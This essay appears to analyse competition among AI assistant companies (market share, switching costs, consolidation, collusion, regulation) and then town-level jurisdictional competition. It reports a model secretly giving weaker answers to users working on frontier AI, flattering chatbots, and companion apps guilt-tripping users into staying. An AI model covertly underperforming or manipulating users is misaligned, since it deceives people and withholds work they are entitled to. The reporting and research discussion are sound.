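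People who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal may have helped Claude grow, but they do not seem to have done OpenAI lasting commercial harm. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Claude went from 60 million to 245 million monthly users, and its market share, as measured by Sensor Tower, rose from 3 to 10.3 per cent. ChatGPT's share fell from 52.8 to 46.4 per cent, but its users increased from 1.05 to 1.11 billion. Sensor Tower calculates each assistant's share from the combined user counts of all assistants, so a person who installs Claude and keeps using ChatGPT still lowers ChatGPT's share. ChatGPT had also been losing about one percentage point a month throughout 2025, and after December it lost about 1.3 a month. That increase is too small to attribute confidently to a boycott, especially as Claude was also attracting people because it was useful for work. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly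 half in the third quarter.

Anthropic faced its own backlash in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page safety document. One paragraph disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to people who seemed to be working on cutting-edge AI models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers and developers were furious within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic had defended the policy as a way to avoid helping the developers most likely to break its rules.

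By the next day the company had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, though it did not remove it. Programmers whose requests were blocked would get a reason, and other users would see that an older model was answering them, according to *Anthropic reverses course on hidden AI restrictions following developer backlash*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its own to make. He co-founded Perplexity, so he has a commercial interest in access to other companies' models, but he is right on this point. The protesters got Anthropic to disclose the restriction, but the company still decided who could use the model for what.

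Complaints worked faster than departures in the August and June cases. A company that gives way within a day has had little time to see how many people will cancel, so it must be reacting to complaints and to fear of what will follow. That fear depends on there being rivals. Anthropic's critics included developers who could take their work to OpenAI or Google, and the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing about a week earlier. Departures had their clearest effect in February, when people deleted an app, but OpenAI also faced public criticism then, and nobody can say which changed the contract.

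The people who won something were also unusual. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, and the Fable protest came from a tiny number of specialists who had large audiences and knew how to read a technical document. An ordinary user would probably have had to depend on one of these specialists to notice the problem, which is fine when the two have the same interests.

### Terms that are hard to judge

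The bookkeeper notices within a minute if her assistant is slow or rude, but if it misapplies a tax rule, she may not find out until the tax office writes to her two years later, or she may never find out. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, and much of an assistant's work fits that description.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 customers and earns eight euros a month from each. It can make its assistant either faster or more accurate on tax. Either improvement would cost 50 cents per customer a month and be worth the same to users. Everyone would notice the extra speed, and 100 people would switch from rivals, so the company would gain 800 euros a month, spend 550 and be 250 better off. Only one person in twenty could detect the better accuracy, so five would switch, and the company would gain 40 euros and spend about 500. It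 will therefore choose speed. If stronger competition doubled the number of people ready to switch, improving speed would become more urgent, but improving accuracy would attract only ten customers and still lose money.

Privacy terms suggest that competing AI companies can converge on weaker protections for users. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford read the policies of six large US developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on people's chats by default. Anthropic, which had competed partly on caution, had been an exception until that August, when it asked consumer users to choose whether it could train on their conversations. The setting was on by default, and the company would keep data from users who left it on for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change doesn't seem to have driven users away, since the number of people using Claude quadrupled in the following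 months.

Defaults mainly affect people who haven't thought about them, though people may have known about this change and not minded, because better training data makes a better assistant. A company that stopped training on its users' data would lose the benefit of that data and gain only the few customers who compare privacy policies.

Advertising is easier for users to see, and competition gave them a choice about it. Altman had once called advertising an undesirable last resort, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). When OpenAI began testing it, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. That promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns little from free users. By May about 17 per cent of ChatGPT's daily users were seeing advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below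 50% for first time*, and OpenAI plans to show them more widely.

OpenAI has promised that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers, but users have no good way of checking. In November the company introduced tools that let businesses manage how they appear on its platform and use their own AI agents to talk to prospective customers. Even without paid influence, commercial arrangements can affect what people see. ChatGPT sends growing numbers of shoppers to Target, Walmart and Costco, while Amazon, which has reportedly restricted ChatGPT's access to its site, has seen no such growth. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the cheapest kettle could therefore miss Amazon's price. Meta has gone further than OpenAI by using people's conversations with its assistant to choose which advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. It has done this since December 2025, and in most countries people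 can't opt out.

Users can reward a worse product when it flatters them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised people so extravagantly that they mocked it online, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It had released the update because trials with users had gone well, even though some of its own testers felt that something was off. People quickly rejected the flattery when they could see through it, but their ratings had favoured it before anyone pointed it out.

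Subtler flattery is better at keeping users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that gave these participants the answers they preferred would therefore have kept more of them as users while serving them worse.

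Companion apps have the clearest reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how these apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the time, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that it had more to tell. In experiments, such tactics kept people chatting for many more messages, but the neediest and most coercive ones also made people more likely to say they would quit the app. So people react against manipulation if they recognise it, which gives companies a reason to use kinds that people don't recognise.

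Frazier accepts that competition works only if customers understand what they are buying, and he thinks they increasingly do. Researchers publish tests of how models behave, and California now requires AI companies to disclose some safety information. He suggests that corporate leaders may be slower to adopt Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, because of its risks. He may be right about corporate leaders, but Grok's share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent in the year to January 2026, according to Apptopia.

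Disclosure can still help people who never read it. Users could not see Anthropic's restriction when it was applied, and critics learned of it because the company had described it in a public document. If a few people read such documents and can draw enough attention to them, a company has to consider what they will find. This works best for a rule that someone can state in a sentence. Starting a protest is much harder when an assistant gives millions of people slightly too much reassurance.

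### Where the revenue comes from now

In late 2024 OpenAI said that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. By November 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, was saying that most revenue came from corporate customers. Yet ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* reports that research supported by OpenAI found more than 70 per cent of ChatGPT queries were unrelated to work.

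Anthropic has depended on businesses for longer. Customers who pay by use supplied 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. This only approximates business revenue, since individuals can pay by use and small firms can take out subscriptions. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, brought in 74 per cent of revenue in the same period. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of the year, which gives Anthropic good reason to listen if one of them complains about a change.

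Governments bring in less money than one might expect from these figures. The Pentagon's contracts of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, less than half a per cent of what OpenAI now earns in a year. But a government can hurt a company in ways that other customers can't. After Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors.

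A smaller share of revenue doesn't by itself make ordinary users less worth serving. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $789 million from subscriptions in 2025, about 17 per cent of its revenue. If the 20 per cent of revenue that did not come from usage in the first half of 2026 was all subscriptions, they brought in about $3.3 billion in six months. Businesses were spending far more, but subscribers had also become much more valuable to Anthropic.

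Competition protects ordinary users less when computing power is short. Anthropic says it has sometimes wanted more capacity than its cloud providers would supply. If a bank that writes software would pay more than a bookkeeper for the same chips, an AI company may tighten the bookkeeper's usage limits even though serving her is profitable. It will also put its best engineers on what the bank wants. She benefits when she and the bank want the same thing, such as fewer mistakes, but the bank has no interest in whether an assistant flatters a lonely teenager.

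Still, a large base of ordinary users gives an AI company advantages that business customers don't. Their conversations cover a wide range of subjects and show where a model fails. Sharp and colleagues describe how a dominant company could use its data to build better agents, which would attract more users and produce more data, a cycle that smaller rivals may be unable to match. People who like an assistant at home may also ask for it at work, and a company known for mistreating its users will find it harder to sell to businesses or to hire.

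Users can also defend a company politically. In March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, TikTok urged its users to call their representatives, and they flooded the offices with calls. The bill became law anyway. But Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in his first term and later said the app had helped him with young voters, repeatedly delayed enforcing it. AI companies that expect to face new laws have a reason to want hundreds of millions of users who would miss them. A company's need for this support gives users some protection, though they can also be fond of a company that quietly gives them poor terms.

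Advertising may do the most to make free users valuable to AI companies again. Meta took in about $165 billion in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising, and had about 3.35 billion daily users, or around $49 per user. OpenAI earns about three dollars a year from each free user. If it got even halfway to Meta's figure, free users would bring in more than $25 billion a year, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to keep them from leaving for Gemini. But advertisers would be paying for those users' attention and for influence over what they buy, and people find it hard to tell when an assistant is wasting their attention or steering them toward bad purchases.

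## What would end competition in the AI market

OpenAI has a reason to keep its free users from switching to Gemini only while Gemini is available. Consolidation could remove that alternative if rivals merged, went bankrupt, came to depend on one another, or fell so far behind that few people wanted their products. Economists and lawyers disagree about how likely this is, and much of their disagreement concerns the cost of building frontier models, the most capable models at any given time.

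### Does frontier AI tend towards monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve all of it more cheaply than two could. Suppose training a model costs *F* and answering a question costs *m*. One company that answers *Q* questions spends *F* + *mQ*. Two companies that share those questions together spend 2*F* + *mQ*, because each must train its own model. If they compete until the price of an answer falls to *m*, neither recovers its training costs, and one may eventually leave the market.

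Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, argue that AI has economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market. A company that has trained a model can sell it to almost any number of people for many kinds of work. According to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarises an earlier version of their paper, the computing power that goes into frontier models grew about fourfold a year for 15 years. If training costs grow faster than the market, fewer companies can afford to compete.

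The summary adds three other advantages for a market leader. A better model attracts more users, whose data can improve it further. People who are used to one assistant are reluctant to learn another. A company with the best model can also use it to speed up research on the next one, which might let it pull far ahead. These advantages had not ended competition by October 2024, when 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. But many digital platform markets were also crowded and loss-making at first, and a few survivors later dominated them.

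Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They describe a company that takes in more than $10 billion and spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering questions. After paying to answer questions, the company has more than $5 billion left, enough for about five such training runs, so the market should have room for several companies.

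Goldstein and Salib also think followers can catch up cheaply. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Spending at the frontier also brings diminishing returns, so a company that spends far less ends up only a little behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a much better model than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made V3 possible.

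On data, they argue that companies now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This requires good practice problems built by engineers, and users' conversations contribute little. But all six developers in King's study appeared to train on those conversations by default, which suggests the data has some value to them.

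A bigger weakness in the argument about costs is that the relevant fixed cost is what a company spends each year to stay near the frontier, which is much more than the cost of one training run. OpenAI is still losing billions of dollars a quarter. Goldstein and Salib attribute the frontier companies' losses to investment in research and growth, and say that earlier investments may well have paid off. But a company that stops investing soon has an outdated model, so it has to keep spending.

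The lead in AI changes hands. By Goldstein and Salib's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model in the past two or three years. In early September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53 points on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, according to its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model led with 58. These changes are evidence against a single company taking over the market, but the lead keeps passing among the same few companies.

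Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In September, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the same index for its best open model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months, as does the technology writer Dash in *How we’ll fight the platform war against Big AI* (2026). In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of about three months.

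Most bookkeeping doesn't need this month's best model, so an open model that is six months behind is a decent alternative for a bookkeeper. But the three highest-scoring open models in Xiaomi's comparison all came from Chinese companies, which could stop giving them away. People also use open models less than their quality would suggest. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research finding that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. The revenue share is so high partly because open models are cheap, but the usage share suggests that many customers stay with closed models even when they could pay less.

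AI that speeds up its maker's own research may become the best reason to expect concentration, though Goldstein and Salib say little about it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is uncertain. If progress speeds up, the gap in quality between the leader's product and that of a company six months behind will grow each year. OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong models to use in their research, so the likelier result, at least at first, is that a few leaders pull ahead of everyone else.

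### What it costs to leave

If a customer has a lot to lose by leaving, a company can treat her much as a monopolist would, even in a market full of rivals. Say an assistant costs 15 euros a month to provide, and all its rivals charge 20. A new user with nothing stored in any assistant will pay no more than 20. But a bookkeeper has used hers for three years. It stores details of forty clients, and she has connected it to her email, bank and invoicing software. She estimates switching would cost her 600 euros in lost working time and mistakes.

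Spread over two years, that is 25 euros a month, so her company can charge her up to 45 before a rival charging 20 looks better. It earns 5 euros a month from the new user and up to 30 from her. That difference can make it worth offering new users free months, as several companies did in India.

A rival that guaranteed her a price of 20 euros would earn only 120 euros from her in two years, so it could not afford to pay more than that towards her moving costs. Her current company could still charge about 40 euros.

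A single price for everyone would protect her for a while. At 20 euros the company earns 5 from each customer. At 45 it loses all the new users but earns 30 from each customer who is as stuck as she is. The company earns more at the higher price once stuck customers make up over a sixth of the total. A company that cares about future growth might wait longer, but it has more reason to raise the price as fewer people are choosing their first assistant. More advertisements, tighter limits or worse privacy terms could serve the same purpose as a higher price.

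Portability, the ability to take data from one provider to another, limits how much a company can charge before its customers leave. If a good transfer tool cut the bookkeeper's switching costs to 120 euros, the most her company could charge would fall from 45 to 25 euros. ChatGPT lets people download their conversations. Since October 2025, Anthropic has let users copy what another assistant remembers about them into Claude, and take Claude's memory elsewhere. These tools move text, but the bookkeeper would still have to reconnect her accounts and check that the new assistant applies three years of corrections as the old one did.

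European law gives her some help. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, and the company must send it directly to a rival on request where technically feasible. European regulators interpret this right as covering what a person typed but not what the company inferred from it. An assistant's note that the bookkeeper worries about a particular client might therefore not be covered, though she could ask for a copy under a separate right of access. The law also doesn't require the new company to use the data.

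The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, but it applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as belonging to a "gatekeeper", a platform that many businesses need to reach their customers. Gatekeepers must give users continuous, real-time access to their data. The Commission decided in 2026 not to extend the act to generative AI services (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). From 12 January 2027, another law, the Data Act, will forbid cloud providers to charge customers for switching. That should help companies that rent machines to run AI more than it helps people who chat with an assistant.

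People can also avoid depending on one assistant by using several at once, as a minority already do. This works well for separate questions but less well when the assistant needs to know everything about a business, because each one learns only part of it. Monthly subscriptions also discourage it, because customers pay full price for a second assistant even if they rarely use it.

Dash wants people to keep their work in open tools that can send each task to whichever company's model suits it. People could then switch companies by choosing another model from a menu, and the companies would compete for every task. Many programmers and businesses already work this way, but Dash admits that the tools are still too clunky and technical for most people.

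### How rivals could lose their independence

A merger can give an AI company control of a product that offers its competitors' models. Cursor, a popular coding tool, let programmers choose among several companies' models. In August 2026 SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Ramzanali and Wheeler had warned in May that common ownership would give Cursor and xAI a reason to favour each other. SpaceX has since renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool still offers other companies' models, but SpaceX could now give its own model the best position or price.

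The chip maker Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face*). Nvidia promised to keep the site open, and it has a commercial reason to do so, since people who download models need chips to run them. But it could make models run best on its own chips or display some more prominently than others. Developers could copy the models to another site fairly easily, which limits the damage Nvidia could do.

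A company can also absorb a rival without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which made an assistant called Pi, and paid Inflection about $650 million for a licence. Inflection remained a separate company, but it had lost most of the people who had made it a competitor.

#### Chips, clouds and messaging apps

Control over something that every AI company needs can weaken competition even if the number of companies stays the same. Three companies own about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Brookings, and all three are also racing to dominate AI. Goldstein and Salib see no monopoly in AI models but agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. They point out that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to break into Nvidia's market. Clubic reports that Anthropic may be paying SpaceX $1.25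 billion a month for computing power, although SpaceX owns a rival assistant. A supplier earning that much from a rival has a reason to keep it in business, but can also learn a lot about its plans.

The best-documented case concerns WhatsApp. Meta used to encourage AI companies to offer assistants on the app, and gave some of them technical support, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban services whose main product was AI. From 15 January 2026 the only general assistant left was Meta's own, which people in Turkey could not remove from WhatsApp. ChatGPT users could switch to ChatGPT's own app, but The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026) lists much smaller services, such as Luzia and Poke, among those that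 lost access. These services would have found it harder to persuade people to install a new app.

Meta offered in March to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, and in May to give them a free month. According to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, the European Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' free access while it investigates whether Meta has broken competition law. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its yearly revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Turkey's competition authority has issued a similar order.

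In its full reasoning, published later, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order came almost five months after the ban took effect, which is quick for a competition case but long for a small company without access to its customers.

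#### Suppliers that cut off their rivals

Many apps run on a model rented from a company that also sells a competing app. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off most of the access that Windsurf, a coding tool, had to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, as Ramzanali and Wheeler recount. Windsurf's users lost a model they liked at a few days' notice. Another company, Cognition, bought Windsurf that July, and Anthropic restored access.

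OpenAI planned to do the same to Cursor after SpaceX bought it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It proposed to end access on 12 November 2026, then extended the deadline. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Grok Build and adds stronger protections against misuse.

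OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports a guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for a product that was more attractive with OpenAI's models. If that is right, programmers kept their choice because both companies would have lost money by ending it. A small app with few customers would have much less bargaining power.

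#### Licences and nationalisation

Governments could deliberately reduce competition, for example by allowing only a few approved companies to train powerful models. No government has nationalised a leading AI company so far. China comes closest to a licensing system. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots they offer to the Chinese public, and many need a security assessment first. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the rules did not create a monopoly. But ChatGPT is not among them, and all the approved services must obey the same censorship rules. Users can therefore switch to a cheaper or cleverer assistant, but not to one that is allowed to discuss what the government forbids.

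A stricter licence might leave far fewer companies, especially if it required expensive security and testing. There could still be a good reason for it. Governments restrict who can run a nuclear power station, and a model that could help people build biological weapons might warrant similar care. But users would need protection from the licence holders, because a new company couldn't simply enter the market and offer them better terms.

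Under nationalisation, people unhappy with an AI service would have to complain instead of switching to a rival. In August 1918, during the First World War, the US government took control of the country's telephone and telegraph companies. It raised long-distance rates and returned the companies to their owners a year later. Callers who disliked the higher rates could not go to a rival, but they could complain to politicians who wanted their votes.

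### Agreements to slow down

AI companies could also stop competing while remaining independent, by colluding. Only a few companies make frontier models, and they publish their prices, so each can easily see what the others charge. Some also do business with each other or own shares in each other. All of this makes colluding easier, though similar terms, such as the common default of training on users' chats, do not prove that companies are doing it.

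In 2026 some leaders of AI companies began to argue openly for restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither promise limited how fast the companies could build new models.

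Suppose the leading companies feared losing control of more powerful models and agreed to a one-year limit on the computing power they use to train any one model. They could still compete on price, privacy and usage limits. Users might even get better terms, because companies with no new model to offer would have to attract customers in other ways, and they could use some of the idle chips to serve people. Cheaper rivals would also have time to catch up.

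The same agreement could hurt users if it went further. Sharing prices, product plans or spare capacity, which a limit on training does not require, would help the companies avoid undercutting one another. A rule that delayed useful features, or made newcomers get the leaders' permission to enter the market, would protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. Even a narrow limit could delay some price cuts, because new models often push down the price of older ones and would arrive more slowly. The agreement would do the least harm if it covered only dangerous training, expired unless renewed, and had the companies report to an independent body rather than to each other.

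Antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrain competition unreasonably, makes such agreements risky. US courts condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices, and usually agreements to limit output, without weighing the reasons for them. They treat some other agreements more leniently, but a safety motive isn't enough to justify one. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could legally campaign together for a law that limits training, and Congress could pass it or exempt a particular agreement from antitrust law. They can also work on common safety standards, which courts judge by their effects on competition.

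EU law is somewhat more flexible. It allows an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and substantial competition remains. A promise to hold back technical progress would not easily meet these conditions. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers had held back a technology that made their products safer for the public. AI companies would have to convince the Commission that holding back benefited the public, and they would be wise to consult it before signing an agreement.

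### Ways to keep competition open

Goldstein and Salib would mostly leave the market alone for now. They draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for their theory of how new products displace old ones. On this view, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need improvements, but not so much that they can't profit from them. A lead of a few months might be about right. This is a reasonable argument against having a government set AI prices and quality standards, but a weaker one against measures that help users leave, because a leading company can profit from a better model without making it hard for users to switch.

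Interoperability, the ability of rival products to work together, makes switching easier. In July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must open its Android phone system to competing assistants, including the voice commands that wake an assistant and the permissions it needs to act in other apps. Google must also share anonymised search data with rivals, including AI services that offer search. It has appealed against both decisions. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), the difficulty is deciding when concerns about privacy and practicality should outweigh demands for interoperability. An assistant that can act in the bookkeeper's banking app could empty her account if someone tricked it. She should be able to choose a rival assistant, but regulators will have to let Google refuse ones that fail a fair security test.

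Meta also complains that European businesses pay for the WhatsApp service that OpenAI and others now get free. That is a better argument for a modest fee than for a ban, and a regulator could check whether the fee reflects what access costs Meta.

Ramzanali and Wheeler want neutrality rules, which would stop companies that sell access to models from discriminating unfairly on price, speed or quality, or cutting off a customer for competing with them. They compare these with the rules that made railways and telephone companies serve everyone on equal terms. But a supplier sometimes has a good reason to refuse a customer. OpenAI accused Musk's companies of breaking contracts, and Clubic reports that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. A neutrality rule would have to let suppliers act against misuse without letting them use it as an excuse to discriminate. Someone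 would also have to settle disputes within days, because a small company could lose its customers before a court ruled.

Governments could instead offer their own AI service. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes publicly funded models that would set a standard of price, quality and ethical development for private companies to match. In 2025 Swiss public universities released a model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government could compete at the frontier, where companies pay enormous sums for scarce engineers and chips. They expect that public money would mostly displace private investment.

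A public provider could be useful without being the best. If it offered an assistant a year behind the leaders for 10 euros, no company could charge the bookkeeper more than 10 euros plus what the better model and not having to switch are worth to her. The more serious objection is that the government would hold people's conversations, could alter the answers, and might stop paying for the service once it no longer needed their support. A public assistant therefore needs independent management and strong privacy rules, and it shouldn't be the only assistant available.

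### Signs that users had lost their exit

Market shares alone would be a poor warning that competition is ending, because several assistants can stay on the market while each locks in its users. The following signs would be more revealing.

- A company charges long-standing users noticeably more than new ones for the same service, and they stay.
- Downloads of a user's data no longer include what the assistant remembers, or companies block tools that import it.
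- The gap between the best closed and open models grows from months to years, or the companies that publish good open models stop and nobody replaces them.
- Leading companies keep their best models for their own apps and sell outsiders only weaker ones.
- Fewer people use a second assistant, while the largest company's share of sessions rises.
- Several independent apps lose access to important models, and neither a regulator nor a better offer gets it back.
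- Companies repeatedly make their terms worse in ways that users notice and dislike, yet few people leave and the companies concede nothing. OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o looked a little like this, but the same response to a large price rise or a serious loss of privacy would be much stronger evidence.

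## States competing for residents and skilled workers

Leaving a government is harder than switching AI assistants, because a resident has to move. Economists call rivalry between governments for mobile residents, workers or capital "jurisdictional competition". They first developed the theory for towns, which are easier to leave than countries, so if the threat of residents leaving doesn't restrain a town's government, it is unlikely to restrain a country's.

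### Shopping for a town

In the 1950s leading economists thought no market could settle how much a government should spend on things people share, such as parks and police. A resident asked what a park is worth to her has a reason to name a low figure, because she would pay less tax and could still enjoy the park. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, agreed that this is true of national spending but argued that it need not be true of local spending, because people can show what they want by moving, for example to a town with good schools and high taxes.

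In Tiebout's model, each town offers a fixed package of taxes and services, and people move to the town whose package suits them best. Each package has an ideal population, at which services cost least per head. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to lose some. People stop moving when nobody can do better elsewhere, and by then each town's spending reflects what its residents want. People get closer to the package they want when there are more towns and the towns differ more.

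In this model, governments don't have to respond to what residents want. Officials can keep the same package forever while people move to the towns that suit them, and a town that suits nobody empties.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that people can move freely and know what every town offers, that there are many towns, and that no town helps or harms its neighbours. It also assumes that nobody's income depends on where she lives, and Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends. A retired investor fits this assumption well because her shares pay the same in any town. A nurse has to live near a hospital that will hire her, and if there is only one, its town can treat her fairly badly before she leaves. The bookkeeper in Porto is in a similar position because her clients are Portuguese.

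In the model, towns also have a reason to keep people out. Tiebout describes a town whose ideal population of 13,000 needs 500 yards of beach. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town cannot double in size without crowding it, so it uses zoning laws and informal agreements among estate agents to stop growing. Latecomers have to take their second choice. One of his examples of a place that wanted more residents was Levittown, near New York, but its developer refused to sell or rent to Black families, so being free to leave their homes did not allow them to move there.

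Theorists have since disagreed about how far the idea extends. Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, showed that a rigorous version works only under special assumptions that make shared services almost like private goods. When he relaxed them, he found cases with no stable outcome and others with a wasteful one. But Wooders (1999), in *Multijurisdictional economies, the Tiebout Hypothesis, and sorting*, reports that cooperative game theory supports a nearly ideal outcome when small groups can provide services efficiently.

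One difficulty is that the people who want a certain kind of town may not divide evenly into towns of the ideal size. If the ideal town has 13,000 people and 20,000 want to live in one, 7,000 are left over. Epple and Nechyba's *Fiscal Decentralization* says that theorists can avoid this problem by treating each group as tiny compared with the whole economy, but that they find land harder to deal with.

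### What governments can take when people can leave

In 1981 Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz asked whether competition among towns would stop governments from enriching themselves if voters couldn't. In their model, all households are alike and can move, and each government taxes housing only to keep the money. Epple and Nechyba explain that the governments still take some money even with infinitely many towns, and stop only if the supply of land and housing in a town can expand without limit.

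Suppose a woman owns a house worth 300,000 euros in a town that charges her 2,000 a year in tax and spends all of it on services. The mayor raises the tax to 3,000 and uses the extra 1,000 to pay his friends. She decides to sell, but buyers will pay less for her house because they can choose one in an honest town nearby. If the interest rate is 5 per cent, paying an extra 1,000 a year for ever is equivalent to paying 20,000 today, so her house now sells for 280,000. The 20,000 she loses by selling would have earned her 1,000 a year in interest, which is the same amount she would lose each year by staying.

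The town doesn't empty, because the lower price attracts another buyer, who pays the higher tax. The owner would be no better off with a thousand honest towns nearby than with ten. The value of the land limits how much the mayor can take. Suppose the land accounted for 100,000 of the original price, which at 5 per cent is worth 5,000 a year. If he took much more than 5,000 a year, houses would sell for less than they cost to build, so builders would stop building and owners would let their houses decay.

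A tenant is better protected because she can rent in an honest town instead, so her landlord has to cut her rent by about 1,000 to keep her. But if every town raised its tax, builders would build fewer houses, and tenants would pay part of the tax through higher rents.

*Standing Tiebout on His Head* (Caplan 2001) makes the same point about owners, who pay the tax if they stay and accept a lower sale price if they leave. *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government* (Powell 2004) extends the point to most taxes that fall on property owners. There is some evidence that towns take advantage of this. *On the Political Economy of Land Value Capitalization* (Gyourko and Tracy 1986) compared 37 US cities and found lower property values where a city paid its workers significantly more than similar public workers earned elsewhere. If the higher pay had only reflected better work, buyers would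 have had no reason to pay less for a house. But with only 37 cities, some other difference between them might explain the result.

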